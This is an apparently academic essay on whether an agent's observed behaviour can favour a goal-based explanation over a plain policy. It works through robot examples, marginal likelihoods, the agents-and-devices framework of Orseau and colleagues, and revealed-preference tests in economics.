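The soft-optimal robot in the second row uses the plain $Q^*$ for the charger reward, with $\lambda = 0.47$, the value that fits best. It does better than the robot in the first row because a soft-optimal robot errs most often in cell 1, where both errors occurred. In the last row, the table of moves has an entry for each of the 20 trials, and the reward is 1 for repeating the entry and 0 for anything else. Both models need the trial number as part of the situation because the robot went right from cell 1 on two trials and left on the other two.

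The models in the last two rows fit better still because they have more adjustable parts. In every row, the goal model and the policy model fit equally well. Comparing the reward for exactly the recorded moves with "goes right 90 percent of the time" would favor the goal model by about 670 to 1, while comparing the table of moves with "wants the charger, errs 10 percent of the time" would favor the policy model by the same factor.

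The second and third rows also illustrate the one-sided version of the argument. If the observer allows only the charger reward and a soft-optimal planner, no goal model can score above −4.64, while a policy model with a separate probability for each cell can reach −2.77.

### From a goal model to a policy model

Premise 1 may seem too quick, because a goal model usually describes much more than a list of probabilities, including what the system perceives, what it believes and how it decides. In *On Agentic Behavioral Modeling*, Ostwald, Bruckner and colleagues (2026) compare such models with data. They treat artificial agents as hypotheses about how people think and judge each agent by how well it accounts for what people do. Their measure of fit is the sum of the log probabilities of the observed actions. To get those probabilities, they average over everything inside the agent that an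 experimenter can't see.

In one of their experiments, 59 people each completed 300 trials. On every trial they saw two striped patches and pressed a button to indicate whether the left or right one had higher contrast. Each correct answer earned a reward of 1, and people were right 82.7 percent of the time on average. The agent in the model perceives the difference in contrast with some random error and chooses the side it judges more likely to have higher contrast. With a small probability $\tau$, it then presses the other button by mistake.

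After averaging over what the agent perceives, the probability that it presses the right-hand button when the true difference in contrast is $c$ is

$$P(\text{right}\mid c)=\tau+(1-2\tau)\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{c+\eta}{\sigma}\right).$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, $\eta$ is a constant bias in perception and $\sigma$ is the size of the random error. Ostwald and colleagues prove that if $\eta$ and $\tau$ are both zero, the agent earns as much reward as its perception allows.

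The formula describes an S-shaped curve of the kind psychologists call a psychometric function. A psychologist can fit the same curve simply to describe which button people press. Then $\eta$ shifts the curve sideways, $\sigma$ sets its steepness and $\tau$ keeps its ends away from 0 and 1. The description includes no beliefs or rewards, but it gives each of the 17,700 recorded choices the same probability as the reward-seeking agent does.

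This also holds for systems that learn. In a second experiment, people had to find out which of two actions was rewarded more often. Ostwald and colleagues show that an agent that updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule makes the same choices as one that follows a version of the Rescorla–Wagner rule, a standard model of learning by trial and error.

A simple case shows why. Suppose the left action pays off with an unknown probability $\mu$ and the right action with probability $1-\mu$. Let $x_t$ be 1 if trial $t$ speaks for the left action, because left paid off or right didn't, and 0 otherwise. If every value of $\mu$ is equally likely at the start, the Bayesian estimate of $\mu$ begins at 0.5 and changes by

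$$m_t=m_{t-1}+\frac{1}{t+2}\,(x_t-m_{t-1}).$$

So a system can produce the same estimates without Bayesian reasoning. It only has to move a number towards each new outcome, a third of the way on the first trial, a quarter on the second and so on, and choose left whenever the number is above one half. This rule depends on past outcomes, so it counts as a policy model only if the "situation" includes them.

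Someone can build a policy model by working out what a goal-seeking agent would do, copying down the probabilities and leaving out the goal. A defender of goals might object that such a model is derived from the goal-based one. That may be a good reason to find the policy model less plausible, but it fits just as well. Someone can also start with a policy model and construct a reward function that produces the same probabilities.

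### From a policy to a goal model

Premise 3 rests on two constructions described earlier. Skalse and colleagues proved that every policy is optimal under some reward. Soft-optimal choice with the reward $\lambda\log\pi(a\mid s)$ also reproduces the probabilities of a noisy policy, as long as no action has a probability of zero.

If the policy gives some actions a probability of zero, soft-optimal choice can't match it exactly but can come as close as we like. For example, suppose a robot gets a reward of 1 for each move to the right and 0 for each move to the left. With $\lambda=0.1$, it makes 20 right moves in a row with a probability of 0.9991, and a smaller $\lambda$ brings this closer to 1. If we allow any planner, the one in Armstrong and Mindermann's proof matches the policy exactly, because it returns that policy whatever the reward is.

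Economists have run into the same problem even when they know the rewards. In quantal response equilibrium, a model of games in the laboratory, players usually choose the actions that pay more, but influences the researcher can't observe sometimes lead them to choose ones that pay less. The model became popular partly because it fitted what people did in experiments. *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Haile, Hortacsu and Kosenok, 2008) proved that it can fit any distribution of behavior in any such game. If a player chooses the worse-paying of two actions 70 percent of the time, a researcher can suppose that a hidden influence outweighs the difference in pay that often. An earlier version of the paper called the model's success in fitting the data "uninformative".

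Few people would accept such a construction as an explanation. Ostwald and colleagues note that a suitable cost function can make any policy optimal, but that this needn't meaningfully explain the behavior. I agree, but copied rewards fit perfectly, so a critic who rejects them for that reason is no longer relying on fit.

Orseau and colleagues met a version of this problem when comparing agents with devices. One of their proposals penalizes a device for the computing time it needs but does not penalize an agent for planning. They warn that if any device can also be written as an agent, everything may then look like an agent. To compensate, they suggest doubling the penalty on the length of a goal's description. This may well lead an observer to a sensible conclusion, but that conclusion will depend partly on how large she makes the penalty.

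### Noise on one side only

Suppose the robot makes 20 moves, all to the right. The policy model "goes right 90 percent of the time" gives this record a probability of $0.9^{20}$, or about 0.12. The goal model, in which an error-free robot wants the charger, gives it a probability of 1. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 8 to 1 in favor of the goal model, and it would rise to about 194 to 1 over 50 such moves. Here a perfect fit seems to favor a goal.

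The two models differ in whether the robot has a goal and in whether it makes errors. We can separate these differences by calculating the probability of the 20 moves under each of the four combinations.

| | No errors | Errs 10 percent of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Wants the charger | 1 | 0.12 |
| Has a habit of going right | 1 | 0.12 |

The values differ by a factor of 8 between the columns but are the same in both rows. So the record is evidence that the robot makes few errors, but not that it has a goal, since an error-free habit fits the record as well as an error-free goal does.

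The goal model seemed better supported only because someone had fixed the policy model's noise at 10 percent. An observer who could adjust the noise after seeing the record would set it to zero. Orseau and colleagues avoid the problem by treating the error rate as unknown for both agents and devices and giving every rate from 0 to 1 equal weight. For an agent with one given goal and a device that always faces the same choice between two actions, both formulas assign a probability of 1/21 to a run of 20 identical, goal-directed moves.

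An engineer could have a good reason to attribute noise to only one explanation. Suppose she knows that the robot has either a controller that plans a route to the charger and never fails, or one that is wired to go right but has a faulty relay that reverses one move in ten. Then 20 right moves favor the planning controller by 8 to 1, but only because she already knew which controller makes errors. If the faulty relay were in the planning controller instead, the same moves would favor the controller wired to go right.

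### A policy model that leaves out part of the situation

So far, the charger has stayed in cell 5. Suppose the observer now moves it to cell 1 for half of the trials, and records two moves from each cell with the charger on the right and two with it on the left. The robot goes right every time the charger is in cell 5 and left every time it is in cell 1.

The goal model "wants the charger" gives these 20 moves a probability of 1. A policy model that uses only the robot's cell can predict the moves no better than a coin flip, because the robot went each way equally often from every cell. It gives the 20 moves a probability of $0.5^{20}$, so they are about a million times more probable under the goal model.

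This is strong evidence that the robot's moves depend on where the charger is, but a rule can depend on that too. "Go right if the charger is in cell 5 and left if it is in cell 1" also gives the record a probability of 1, and an engineer could build it from a light sensor and a switch. The million-to-one figure favors the goal only over a rule that ignores the charger. The observer still has no reason to prefer the goal to the rule that takes account of the charger.

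In the grid-world experiments of Orseau and colleagues, agents can use information about position that devices can't. The system moves among walls and four colored balloons. A device can respond only to its last move and to what is directly in front of it, which may be a wall, an empty cell or one of the balloons, so there are 24 possible contexts. For an agent, they calculate the best move from every position on the grid. If a system takes different routes from two positions where the same thing is in front of it, an agent may fit its path better than any of these devices can. A device that could also respond to its position could match the agent move for move.

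Their general definition does allow this, since it lets a device's output depend on its entire history of inputs and outputs. They may well be right to leave such a device out of a simple experiment, because it would need a long list of positions and moves. But someone who prefers the agent for that reason prefers it because its description is shorter.

### A goal named before the data

So far the observer has chosen her models after seeing the moves. Suppose instead that she says beforehand that the robot wants the charger in cell 5, and it then goes right 20 times out of 20. After watching the same moves, a colleague says that the robot has a habit of going right. The observer seems to deserve more credit, because her prediction could have been wrong.

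Many philosophers of science would say that a theory gains more or better support from evidence it predicts than from evidence it accommodates, a view described in *State of the field*, a review of this debate. Evidence counts as predicted if the scientists didn't take it into account when they built the theory, even if it was already known. Roberts and Pashler similarly argue in *How persuasive is a good fit?* that a good fit doesn't show how many possible results the theory could not have fitted. Their *Reply to Rodgers and Rowe (2002)* adds that a fit means something only if the theory might plausibly have failed, and it accepts Kepler's work as an example where it was easy to see how the data could have contradicted the theory.

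But the credit is for the prediction, whether or not it mentions a goal. If the colleague had announced in advance that the robot would go right in every cell, he would have taken the same risk, because his rule and an error-free desire for the charger each allow only one of the 32 policies without randomness. If he had predicted this and the observer had come up with the charger reward only after seeing the moves, the colleague would deserve the extra credit.

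Naming the goal early doesn't change the comparison of best fits either, because the habit still gives the moves a probability of 1. The timing matters only if we average over all the rules the colleague might have proposed, most of which would have failed.

### Fitting the noise

The table of recorded moves fits better than any other policy model, but nobody would use it to predict what the robot will do next. Forster and Sober (1994) use curve fitting to explain why in *How to Tell When Simpler, More Unified, or Less Ad Hoc Theories*. Infinitely many curves pass through every data point, but scientists often prefer a smooth curve that misses some, so they must care about more than fit. A very bumpy curve follows the accidents in the data as well as the pattern, which statisticians call overfitting, and the accidents will be different next time.

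For example, suppose the corridor robot really does go right 90 percent of the time in every cell, and the observer repeats the 20 trials in the same order. On average, "always goes right" will mispredict 2 of the new moves. The table of recorded moves will mispredict 3.6 on average, because it will miss a tenth of the 18 moves it lists as right and nine tenths of the 2 it lists as left. The goal model that ties with the table on the old data rewards exactly the recorded moves, so it makes the same predictions as the table and the same errors on the new data.

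According to Forster and Sober, the traditional view was that the data can't indicate what form a curve should take, so that scientists have to rely on prior probabilities, simplicity or background theory. They argue that the data can help after all, because of a result that Akaike published in 1973. It estimates how accurately a family of models will predict new data from the same source. For a family with $k$ adjustable parameters, the estimate is

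$$\log L_{\max}-k,$$

where $L_{\max}$ is the likelihood of the family's best-fitting member. Each parameter costs one point because it gives the model another way to follow accidents. The estimate is meant for large samples, so with 20 moves it is only an illustration, especially for a model with a parameter for every move. For the record of 18 right moves and 2 left moves, it gives these scores.

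| How the probability of going right varies | Parameters | Best log-likelihood | Akaike's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is the same in every cell | 1 | −6.50 | −7.50 |
| It follows the pattern for a soft-optimal robot that wants the charger | 1 | −4.64 | −5.64 |
| It has its own value in each cell | 5 | −2.77 | −7.77 |
| It has its own value on each trial | 20 | 0 | −20 |

The perfect fit now ranks last, and the soft-optimal pattern ranks first. This ranking doesn't favor the goal, because Akaike's estimate uses only the best likelihood and the number of parameters. A policy model can have the same pattern, with errors most common in cell 1 and one parameter for how common errors are overall, and it will get the same −5.64. So the estimate can help the observer decide which probabilities to believe, but not whether a goal produces them.

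Hardly anyone would think of this exact pattern without first thinking of the charger. An observer could reasonably count that in favor of the goal model, and with much more data of this kind it might become a serious consideration. In Bayes' rule, however, it belongs in $P(G)$ and $P(H)$, the probabilities she gave the two models before seeing any moves.

### When a fit can never favor a goal

All these cases depend on which models the observer allows. Let $\mathcal G$ be the set of policies that the allowed goal models can produce, and $\mathcal H$ the set that the allowed policy models can state. If every policy in $\mathcal G$ is also in $\mathcal H$, then for every possible record

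$$\max_{\pi\in\mathcal G}L(\pi)\;\le\;\max_{\pi\in\mathcal H}L(\pi),$$

because a maximum over a larger set can't be smaller. If the two sets are the same, the best fits are equal. (If a set has no best member, as when soft-optimal choice only approaches a policy, the same holds for the limit that its members approach.)

The condition is also close to necessary. Suppose $\mathcal G$ contains a policy that nothing in $\mathcal H$ comes close to, and the robot follows it. If the observer keeps returning the robot to the situations where the policies differ, the frequencies of its moves will approach that policy's probabilities, and the gap in fit between that policy and every policy model will keep growing. This happened to the policy model that ignored the charger and to the one that had to err 10 percent of the time.

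The claim that a fit can never by itself favor a goal therefore holds under these conditions:

- The data consist of actions and the situations in which they occurred, and both models agree about how the environment works. If the observer also opens up the robot and examines its controller, she has evidence of another kind.
- Policy models may use all the information that goal models use, including past events and the trial number if the goals depend on them.
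- Policy models may have any level and pattern of noise that the goal models can produce.
- The observer compares the best fit on each side.

To conclude that the two sides are exactly level, we also have to assume that goal models can produce every policy that the policy models can represent. Otherwise, a fit may favor the policy models.

The last condition in the list matters because Bayes' rule compares two classes of models by their marginal likelihoods, not by their best members. Marginal likelihoods are averages over all the members of a class, and they can differ even when $\mathcal G$ and $\mathcal H$ are the same set. To calculate them, the observer has to specify how probable each goal and each rule was before she saw the robot move.

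## How much a fit counts depends on what else the model could have fitted

Suppose a delivery robot passes 20 junctions on a trip, each with two exits. It could be heading for the depot, the shop, the school or the station. Each destination has one best path, and all four paths are different. At all 20 junctions, the robot takes the best exit for reaching the depot.

A lookup table of the robot's 20 turns fits the trip as well as the goal of reaching the depot does, so comparing best fits gives a tie. But there were only four destinations to choose from, while someone could write $2^{20}=1{,}048{,}576$ different tables for 20 junctions. The marginal likelihood takes this into account. For a class of models $M$ with members $m_1, m_2,\dots$, it is

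$$P(D\mid M)=\sum_i P(D\mid m_i)\,P(m_i\mid M),$$

where $P(m_i\mid M)$ is the weight that the observer gave to each member before seeing the data $D$.

### Four destinations and a million tables

The trip has probability 1 if the destination is the depot and 0 if it is any of the other three, so with equal weights on the four destinations, its average probability is 1/4. Only one of the $2^{20}$ tables matches the trip, so its average probability over all tables is $2^{-20}$. The trip therefore favors the goal over the tables by a factor of $2^{20}/4=262{,}144$.

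Flexible classes lose such comparisons because, under each class, the marginal likelihoods of all possible trips add up to 1. The class of tables can fit any of a million trips, so its probability is spread among all of them. The class of four destinations allows only four trips, and each has a probability of a quarter.

Goals don't have to be destinations. Every table has a reward copied from it. If the observer admits all of these rewards as goals, with equal weights, the goal class can also fit any trip, and the factor of 262,144 drops to 1.

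The observer may also consider fewer policy models. Suppose the best path to the depot alternates between left and right, and the observer considers only two habits, "alternate between left and right" and "always go left". One of the two fits, so the marginal likelihood of the habit explanation is 1/2, and it is favored over the goal by 2 to 1.

| Class of models | Members | Marginal likelihood of the trip |
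|---|---|---|
| Four destinations | 4 | 1/4 |
| Rewards copied from tables | 1,048,576 | 1/1,048,576 |
| All lookup tables | 1,048,576 | 1/1,048,576 |
| Two simple habits | 2 | 1/2 |

When the models make no errors, a class's marginal likelihood is the share of its weight on members that fit. The size of a class therefore matters less than where its weight is. An observer who is unsure about copied rewards could give them half the weight of the goal class and divide the other half among the four destinations. The class would then have over a million members, but its marginal likelihood would fall only to just over 1/8, still about 131,000 times that of the tables. Similarly, a policy class with half its weight on the two habits and half on the tables has a marginal likelihood just over 1/4, almost the same as that of the four destinations alone.

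Errors reduce the goal class's lead over the tables but don't have to eliminate it. Suppose the robot takes the wrong exit at some unknown rate, and every rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely beforehand. If all 20 turns match the depot, the goal class leads the tables by a factor of about 12,500. If 18 match, the factor is about 66, assuming that each of the other destinations matches about half the turns. Adding errors to the tables changes nothing, because the tables as a class already give every trip the same probability.

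### Predicting one turn at a time

An observer can also calculate the marginal likelihood without listing all the possible trips. She predicts the first turn, looks at it, updates the weights of the models, predicts the second turn, and so on. By the product rule for probabilities,

$$\log P(D\mid M)=\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log P(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1},M),$$

where $x_t$ is the turn at junction $t$. Each term scores one prediction. The score is 0 if the observer was certain of the turn that the robot took, and negative otherwise.

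Suppose the best exit at the first junction is left for the depot and the shop, and right for the school and the station. The robot goes left. At the second junction, the way to the depot is right and the way to the shop is left, and the robot goes right. The observer who considers the four destinations gives each of these turns a probability of 1/2. After the second turn, she knows the robot is going to the depot and predicts the other 18 turns with certainty. Her total score is $2\log\tfrac12=-1.39$.

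An observer who considers all the tables never gets better at predicting, because even after 19 turns two tables are left, one with a left turn at the last junction and one with a right. She gives every turn a probability of 1/2 and ends with a score of −13.86. The class of copied rewards gets the same score for the same reason. An observer who considers only the two habits is certain of the first turn, because both begin with a left turn. She gives the second turn a probability of 1/2 and is certain of the rest, so she ends with a score of −0.69.

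*A Parsimonious Tour of Bayesian Model Uncertainty* (2019) traces this way of splitting up the marginal likelihood to Dawid's 1984 work on sequential prediction. The sum resembles cross-validation, where statisticians fit a model to part of the data and test it on the rest. *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* notes that, unlike cross-validation, sequential prediction never uses later outcomes to predict earlier ones and predicts each outcome exactly once.

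Fong and Holmes (2019), in *On the marginal likelihood and cross-validation*, prove that the marginal likelihood is equivalent to a cross-validation that holds out every possible subset of the data in turn. This cross-validation averages the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gives to the held-out data after learning from the rest. So although the observer calculates the marginal likelihood from data she has already seen, it measures how well the model predicts data it hasn't learned from, unlike the best fit.

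### Agents and devices in a grid world

*Agents and Devices*, by Orseau and colleagues, uses marginal likelihoods to decide whether a goal or a rule better describes a moving object. The idea is based on what Dennett calls the physical stance and the intentional stance. In the intentional stance, people predict what a thing will do by treating it as a rational agent. The paper leaves out Dennett's design stance, in which people predict what a thing will do from what it is designed to do.

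Their counterpart of the physical stance is a mixture of devices, and their counterpart of the intentional stance is a mixture of agents. A mixture is a weighted average over a class, so the probability it gives to a path is a marginal likelihood. They give the two mixtures equal prior probability, and the probability that the object is an agent is then

$$P(\text{agent}\mid D)=\frac{M_g(D)}{M_g(D)+M_d(D)},$$

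where $M_g$ is the mixture of agents and $M_d$ the mixture of devices.

In the grid with four balloons, the agent mixture contains only four goals, one for each balloon. The device mixture contains every rule that assigns a move to each of the 24 contexts (combinations of the last move and the contents of the next cell). With four possible moves, there are $4^{24}$, or about 280 trillion, deterministic rules.

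A class that large need not lose here as the tables did at the junctions, because the object keeps returning to the same few contexts, whereas the robot came to each junction only once. The first time the object is in a context, the device mixture gives each move a probability of 1/4. If the object keeps making the same move there, that move's probability rises to 2/5 on the second visit, 1/2 on the third and 4/7 on the fourth. The mixture loses some probability while it learns a rule for each context that occurs, but it loses no probability on contexts that never occur.

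The table gives negative log marginal likelihoods, so lower numbers are better. A difference of 1 corresponds to a factor of 2.7 in marginal likelihood.

| Path | Devices | Agents | Which the path favors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | Devices, by about 300 million to 1 |
| Follows the walls | 20.09 | 45.55 | Devices, by about 100 billion to 1 |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | Agents, by about 940 to 1 |
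| Takes 66 steps to reach a balloon instead of 36 | 83.53 | 72.04 | Agents, by about 100,000 to 1 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | Devices, by about 12 to 1 |

The object that takes a detour still counts as an agent, even though almost half of its steps were unnecessary. Orseau and colleagues explain that the balloon in this example is hard to reach, which makes up for the poor route. The evidence for agency is even stronger than with the direct route, partly because the path is longer.

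For the random path, the probability of a device is 92 percent, but that figure only compares two mixtures that both explain the path poorly. Choosing each of the four moves with probability 1/4 would give a score of $100\log 4=138.6$, which is better than either mixture's score.

The results for circling and wall-following depend on there being only four goals. Orseau and colleagues mention that someone might describe the second object as wanting to avoid walls, but say that it no longer looks like an agent once we notice the rule "when there is a wall in front, turn right". The rule may be the better description, but the experiment can't show this because no agent in the mixture wants to avoid walls. The factor of 100 billion is evidence against the claim that the object was going to one of the balloons, and a reward for staying clear of walls might have fitted its behavior much better.

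### The same path with a different class of agents

On another path, the object heads for one balloon but turns towards a different one before it gets there. Each agent in the original mixture keeps the same goal throughout, so part of the path looks very inefficient whichever goal the agent has. These agents score 92.14 and the devices score 64.49, where lower is better, which favors devices by about a trillion to 1.

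Orseau and colleagues then replaced the agents with ones that switch to a different goal at step $t$ with probability $1/(t+1)$. The object's moves and the class of devices stayed the same, but the score of the agent mixture fell to 30.30, so the path now favors agents by about 700 trillion to 1.

Baker and colleagues had already pointed out in 2009 that people often change goals on the way, so there was an independent reason to let agents switch. Changing a class only because it gave the wrong answer would be a poor way to test it. If the agent never switches, allowing for the possibility raises the score after $t$ steps by at most $\log(t+1)$, which is only about 4.6 for 100 steps. An observer who had split the weight equally between fixed and switching goals from the beginning would still have found that the path favors agents by about 350 trillion to 1.

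The low probability of switching goals keeps this class from fitting everything. If agents could switch freely at every step, the class would fit any path on which each move brings the object closer to some balloon, and a good fit would count for much less.

Someone who prefers devices could also enlarge that class by letting the devices respond to the object's position. But if the mixture has to learn a separate rule for each position, it gives the first move from each new position a probability of only 1/4. On a path that never revisits a position, the mixture therefore predicts no better than chance, even though one of its members fits the path perfectly.

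### Charging for computing time

Orseau and colleagues also describe a more general version in which the devices are all possible computer programs. A program $\ell$ bits long gets a weight of $2^{-\ell}$, and goals get weights in the same way.

Some of these programs are planners. Given a goal, they work out the best move and make it. If the planning part takes $c$ bits, then for every agent there is a device that behaves identically and is only $c$ bits longer than the description of the agent's goal. It follows that

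$$M_d(D)\ge 2^{-c}M_g(D).$$

The agents can therefore never be favored by more than $2^c$ to 1, however long the observer watches. With $c=20$, the limit is about a million to 1.

A short routine can turn any device into a reward for doing what the device does, so the agents can't do worse than the devices by more than a fixed factor either. This is closely related to simplicity's failure to separate planner from reward.

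A speed prior, which also gives less weight to programs that take longer to run, makes the general version easier to compute. But it penalizes planning time only for devices, which greatly weakens the limit on how strongly the evidence can favor agents and leaves the opposite limit in place. A long record could then favor agents by an enormous factor, but devices by at most a modest one. This is the reason for the warning that everything may look like an agent.

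As a remedy, Orseau and colleagues suggest doubling the penalty on the length of goals, which affects long descriptions most. The penalty on a 10-bit goal rises by 10 bits, while the penalty on a reward copied from a complicated device might rise by 1,000.

### Utility functions that fit a household's shopping

Economists face a similar problem when they test whether someone's purchases fit the theory that people maximize some utility function. They require that the person could always be better off with more of something, which excludes the trivial function that rates all purchases equally.

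Crawford and De Rock (2013), in *Empirical Revealed Preference*, explain the standard test, which comes from a theorem Afriat published in 1967. Suppose a shopper spends €12 on fruit each week. In the first week, apples cost €1 and pears cost €2, and she buys 2 apples and 5 pears. In the second week, the prices are swapped, and she buys 5 apples and 2 pears. Each week she could have bought the other week's basket for €9. No utility function of the permitted kind fits, because her first choice implies that she prefers the first basket and her second choice implies the opposite. By Afriat's theorem, a utility function fits whenever the purchases contain no such contradiction, either between two baskets or in a cycle of three or more.

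But passing this test may be easy. *The Power of Nonparametric Tests of Preference Maximization* (Bronars, 1987) measures how easy by calculating how often random purchases would fail. In the example, the shopper fails only if she buys fewer than 4 apples in the first week, when apples are cheap, and fewer than 4 pears in the second, when pears are cheap. If she picks a random point on her budget line each week, each of these has probability 1/3, so she fails with probability 1/9, which is the power of the test. If only her budget had changed, and not the prices, the power would have been zero.

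The economist Reinhard Selten proposed in 1991 to score a theory by

$$\text{pass rate}-\text{area},$$

where the area is the share of possible behavior that the theory allows. For shopping data, economists usually take the area to be 1 minus Bronars's power, so here it is 8/9. Even if every shopper in a sample passed, the score would only be 0.11.

Selten's area is closely connected to the marginal likelihood. If a theory gives equal probability to all the behavior it allows, a record that passes favors the theory over random choice by a factor of 1 divided by the area. This factor is 9/8 for the two weeks of shopping. For the four destinations, the area is $4/2^{20}$, so the factor is 262,144. For rewards copied from tables, the area is 1, so a perfect fit scores 0 on Selten's measure and doesn't favor the theory over random choice. The same is true of the quantal response model that Haile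 and colleagues examined.

In *How Demanding Is the Revealed Preference Approach to Demand?*, Beatty and Crawford (2011) applied Selten's score to household data from a large panel of Spanish consumers. They wanted to know whether a high pass rate is a success for economic theory or a sign that "almost anything goes". They concluded that using the score can greatly change how well the theory seems to perform.

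Demuynck's *Statistical inference for measures of predictive success* (2015) shows how large the change can be. He tested four theories on 671 Spanish households, each with eight quarters of purchases in 14 categories, and generated 1,000 sets of random purchases for each household. The pass rates in the table follow from the scores he reports.

| Theory | Households that pass | Random purchases that pass | Selten's score |
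|---|---|---|---|
| Households maximize some utility function each quarter | 92% | 91% | 0.012 |
| They also plan their spending over time | 0.1% | 0.02% | 0.001 |
| They plan, and last quarter's smoking affects what they enjoy now | 26% | 23% | 0.033 |
| They plan, and smoking builds up an addiction that gradually fades | 53% | 38% | 0.151 |

The theory in the first row fits 92 percent of households, but its score isn't reliably different from zero (the 95 percent confidence interval is −0.008 to 0.033). The addiction theory fails for nearly half of the households and still has the best score, because it rules out much more behavior. Its interval is the only one of the four that is clearly above zero.

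Economists disagree about how to combine the two rates. Selten derived the difference between them from a set of axioms, and Crawford and De Rock note that other axioms would lead to other formulas. If we divide the pass rate by the area instead, the second theory ranks first with a ratio of 6.7. But only one household passed that theory's test, and the ratio's confidence interval runs from −6.5 to 19.8.

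Economists disagree about what to compare a theory with. Few people shop by picking random points on a budget line, and Crawford and De Rock describe a proposal by Andreoni and colleagues to draw the random purchases from what people in the data bought instead. Gauthier, Malhotra and Troccoli Moretti (2026), in *A Frequentist Approach to Revealed Preference Analysis*, avoid choosing one particular alternative. They assume that small changes in prices and income lead to limited changes in purchases, and calculate how many purchases would be enough to detect any shopper whose choices are more than a given distance from rational. They describe their results as mainly theoretical, because using them requires knowing how strongly purchases respond to prices, which may be hard to find out.

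Passing a test more often than a random shopper would doesn't show that households have goals, whichever random shopper economists choose. Suppose a family spends the same share of its budget on each category every quarter out of habit. Its purchases will pass the first test however many quarters economists observe, because maximizing a Cobb-Douglas utility function also produces fixed shares. The family's record could therefore strongly favor utility maximization over random shopping without favoring it over habit.

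### The choice of prior

One objection is that the observer's prior determines the conclusion. The same 20 turns by the same robot favor the goal by 262,144 to 1 if the alternatives are all the lookup tables, and by 250 to 1 if they are 1,000 equally weighted habits, one of which fits. If there are only two habits, the turns count against the goal by 2 to 1.

A stronger version of the objection compares single models instead of classes. Suppose the observer begins by giving the class of four destinations and the class of lookup tables equal probability, divided evenly within each class. The depot then has a probability of 1/8 and the table that turns out to match has a probability of $2^{-21}$, so the depot is 262,144 times as probable as that table. The ratio is the same after the trip, because both models fit perfectly. The trip changed the odds between the classes only by eliminating three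 destinations and 1,048,575 tables. A critic who already believed the robot was following this particular table has no reason to change his mind.

Defenders can accept this and answer that few people would have thought so. A theory that fits everything has many versions, and scientists normally give it less credit when nearly all of them fail. The critic has to explain why he gave so much weight to one table out of a million before he saw the trip. If he picked it only afterwards, he is again comparing best fits.

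When the factor is large, observers can also disagree considerably about the weights and still reach the same conclusion. If the observer had given the depot a weight of only 1 percent, because she thought the other destinations much more likely, the trip would still favor the goal over the tables by about 10,000 to 1. But the weights can change the conclusion when the policy models include a simple rule. Alternating between left and right is a natural habit to consider in advance, and someone who gives it a weight of more than 1/4 will find that the trip favors the policy models.

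Sometimes the observer knows enough to set the weights without relying on the robot's behavior. For instance, the delivery company may have only four customers in the area, or the manufacturer may sell the robot with just two built-in routes. Without such knowledge, she can repeat the calculation with different weights and report which conclusions change. Orseau and colleagues accept that the verdict is subjective and may even depend on how much the observer can compute. Two observers who disagree may then both be right, and the calculation can't settle their disagreement.

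Fong and Holmes suggest making the result less sensitive to the prior by starting with a training phase whose predictions don't count towards the score, since the weights matter most when the models have learned little. If the first two junctions are for training, the four destinations and the two habits both predict the remaining 18 turns perfectly and tie with a score of 0. The tables, which can't learn, score −12.48. Leaving out the early predictions therefore removes the goal's 2 to 1 disadvantage against the habits but hardly affects its advantage over the tables.

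More data can also reduce the influence of the prior. Orseau and colleagues point out that in their general version, the effect of the initial weights on predictions quickly disappears as the record gets longer. But more data only helps to choose between models that predict different behavior. More trips by the same path would leave the odds between the depot and the alternating habit at 2 to 1. The odds would change only if the depot moved or a road closed so that the best path no longer alternated.

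## What goal models predict in situations that were not fitted

A small change to the setup can distinguish the charger goal from the habit of going right, which watching the corridor robot for longer can't do. Suppose the robot moves by pressing one of two buttons, left or right, and has pressed the right button on every trial so far. The observer can move the charger from cell 5 to cell 1. She can also swap the wires, so that the left button moves the robot right and vice versa.

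### A moved charger and swapped buttons

The table shows which button each explanation predicts. The predictions in the first two rows assume that the robot plans well and knows what has changed.

| Explanation | Charger moved to cell 1 | Buttons swapped | Both changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants the charger | Left | Left | Right |
| Wants to be in cell 5 | Right | Left | Left |
| Has a reward of 1 for pressing the right button | Right | Right | Right |
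| Has a habit of pressing the right button | Right | Right | Right |

The last two rows agree in every column and would still agree after any other change to where the buttons lead, because the reward in the third row depends only on the button. With the buttons swapped, a robot with this reward runs to the left-hand wall and pushes against it forever. A reward copied from a policy makes the same predictions as that policy, so no experiment can provide evidence for it over the policy.

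The charger goal makes a prediction that could turn out wrong. Suppose again that the robot errs 10 percent of the time under either explanation. After the charger moves, a single press of the left button is 9 times as probable under the charger goal as under the habit, and three in a row are 729 times as probable. A single press of the right button is 9 times as probable under the habit as under the charger goal.

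The observer should make the changes one at a time. If she makes both at once, a robot trying to reach the charger presses the right button, just as a robot acting from habit would. She needs both tests. A robot that always presses the button on the charger's side passes the first test but fails the second, because after the swap that button takes it away from the charger.

Some copied rewards make no prediction about a new situation. Suppose the observer leaves the charger in cell 5 and adds a sixth cell to its right. The charger goal predicts that a robot in cell 6 will press left, while the habit predicts that it will press right and hit the wall. A reward copied cell by cell has no entry for cell 6, and the old record gives her no reason to choose one number over another.

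No test of this kind can distinguish a robot that wants the charger from one that hates it and always picks the worst available policy by its own reward function.

### What the robot knows about the change

If someone swaps the wires overnight, a robot that wants the charger will probably press the right button in the morning, notice that it is moving left, and only then switch to the left button. So its first presses are weak evidence of its goal. If it is still pressing the right button a week later, either it doesn't want the charger or it can't learn what the buttons do.

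In *Math for AI Safety*, Lionel Levine (2026) describes a pizza delivery drone whose map mislabels a highway as the destination. The drone sets the pizza down in traffic, although nothing is wrong with its goal. He also describes the opposite case, a device that seems to have a goal until someone rewires it. A thermostat connected to an air conditioner instead of a heater will chill the room, because it turns on the air conditioner whenever the temperature drops, which lowers the temperature further.

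An agent that still succeeded after such rewirings would have to keep track of how its environment works. Levine presents a theorem by Richens and Everitt that makes this precise for agents facing a single decision. An experimenter changes the environment in many ways, tells the agent about each change, and observes its policy. If the agent always does nearly as well as possible, its policies determine an approximate causal model of everything relevant to its goal in almost all such problems.

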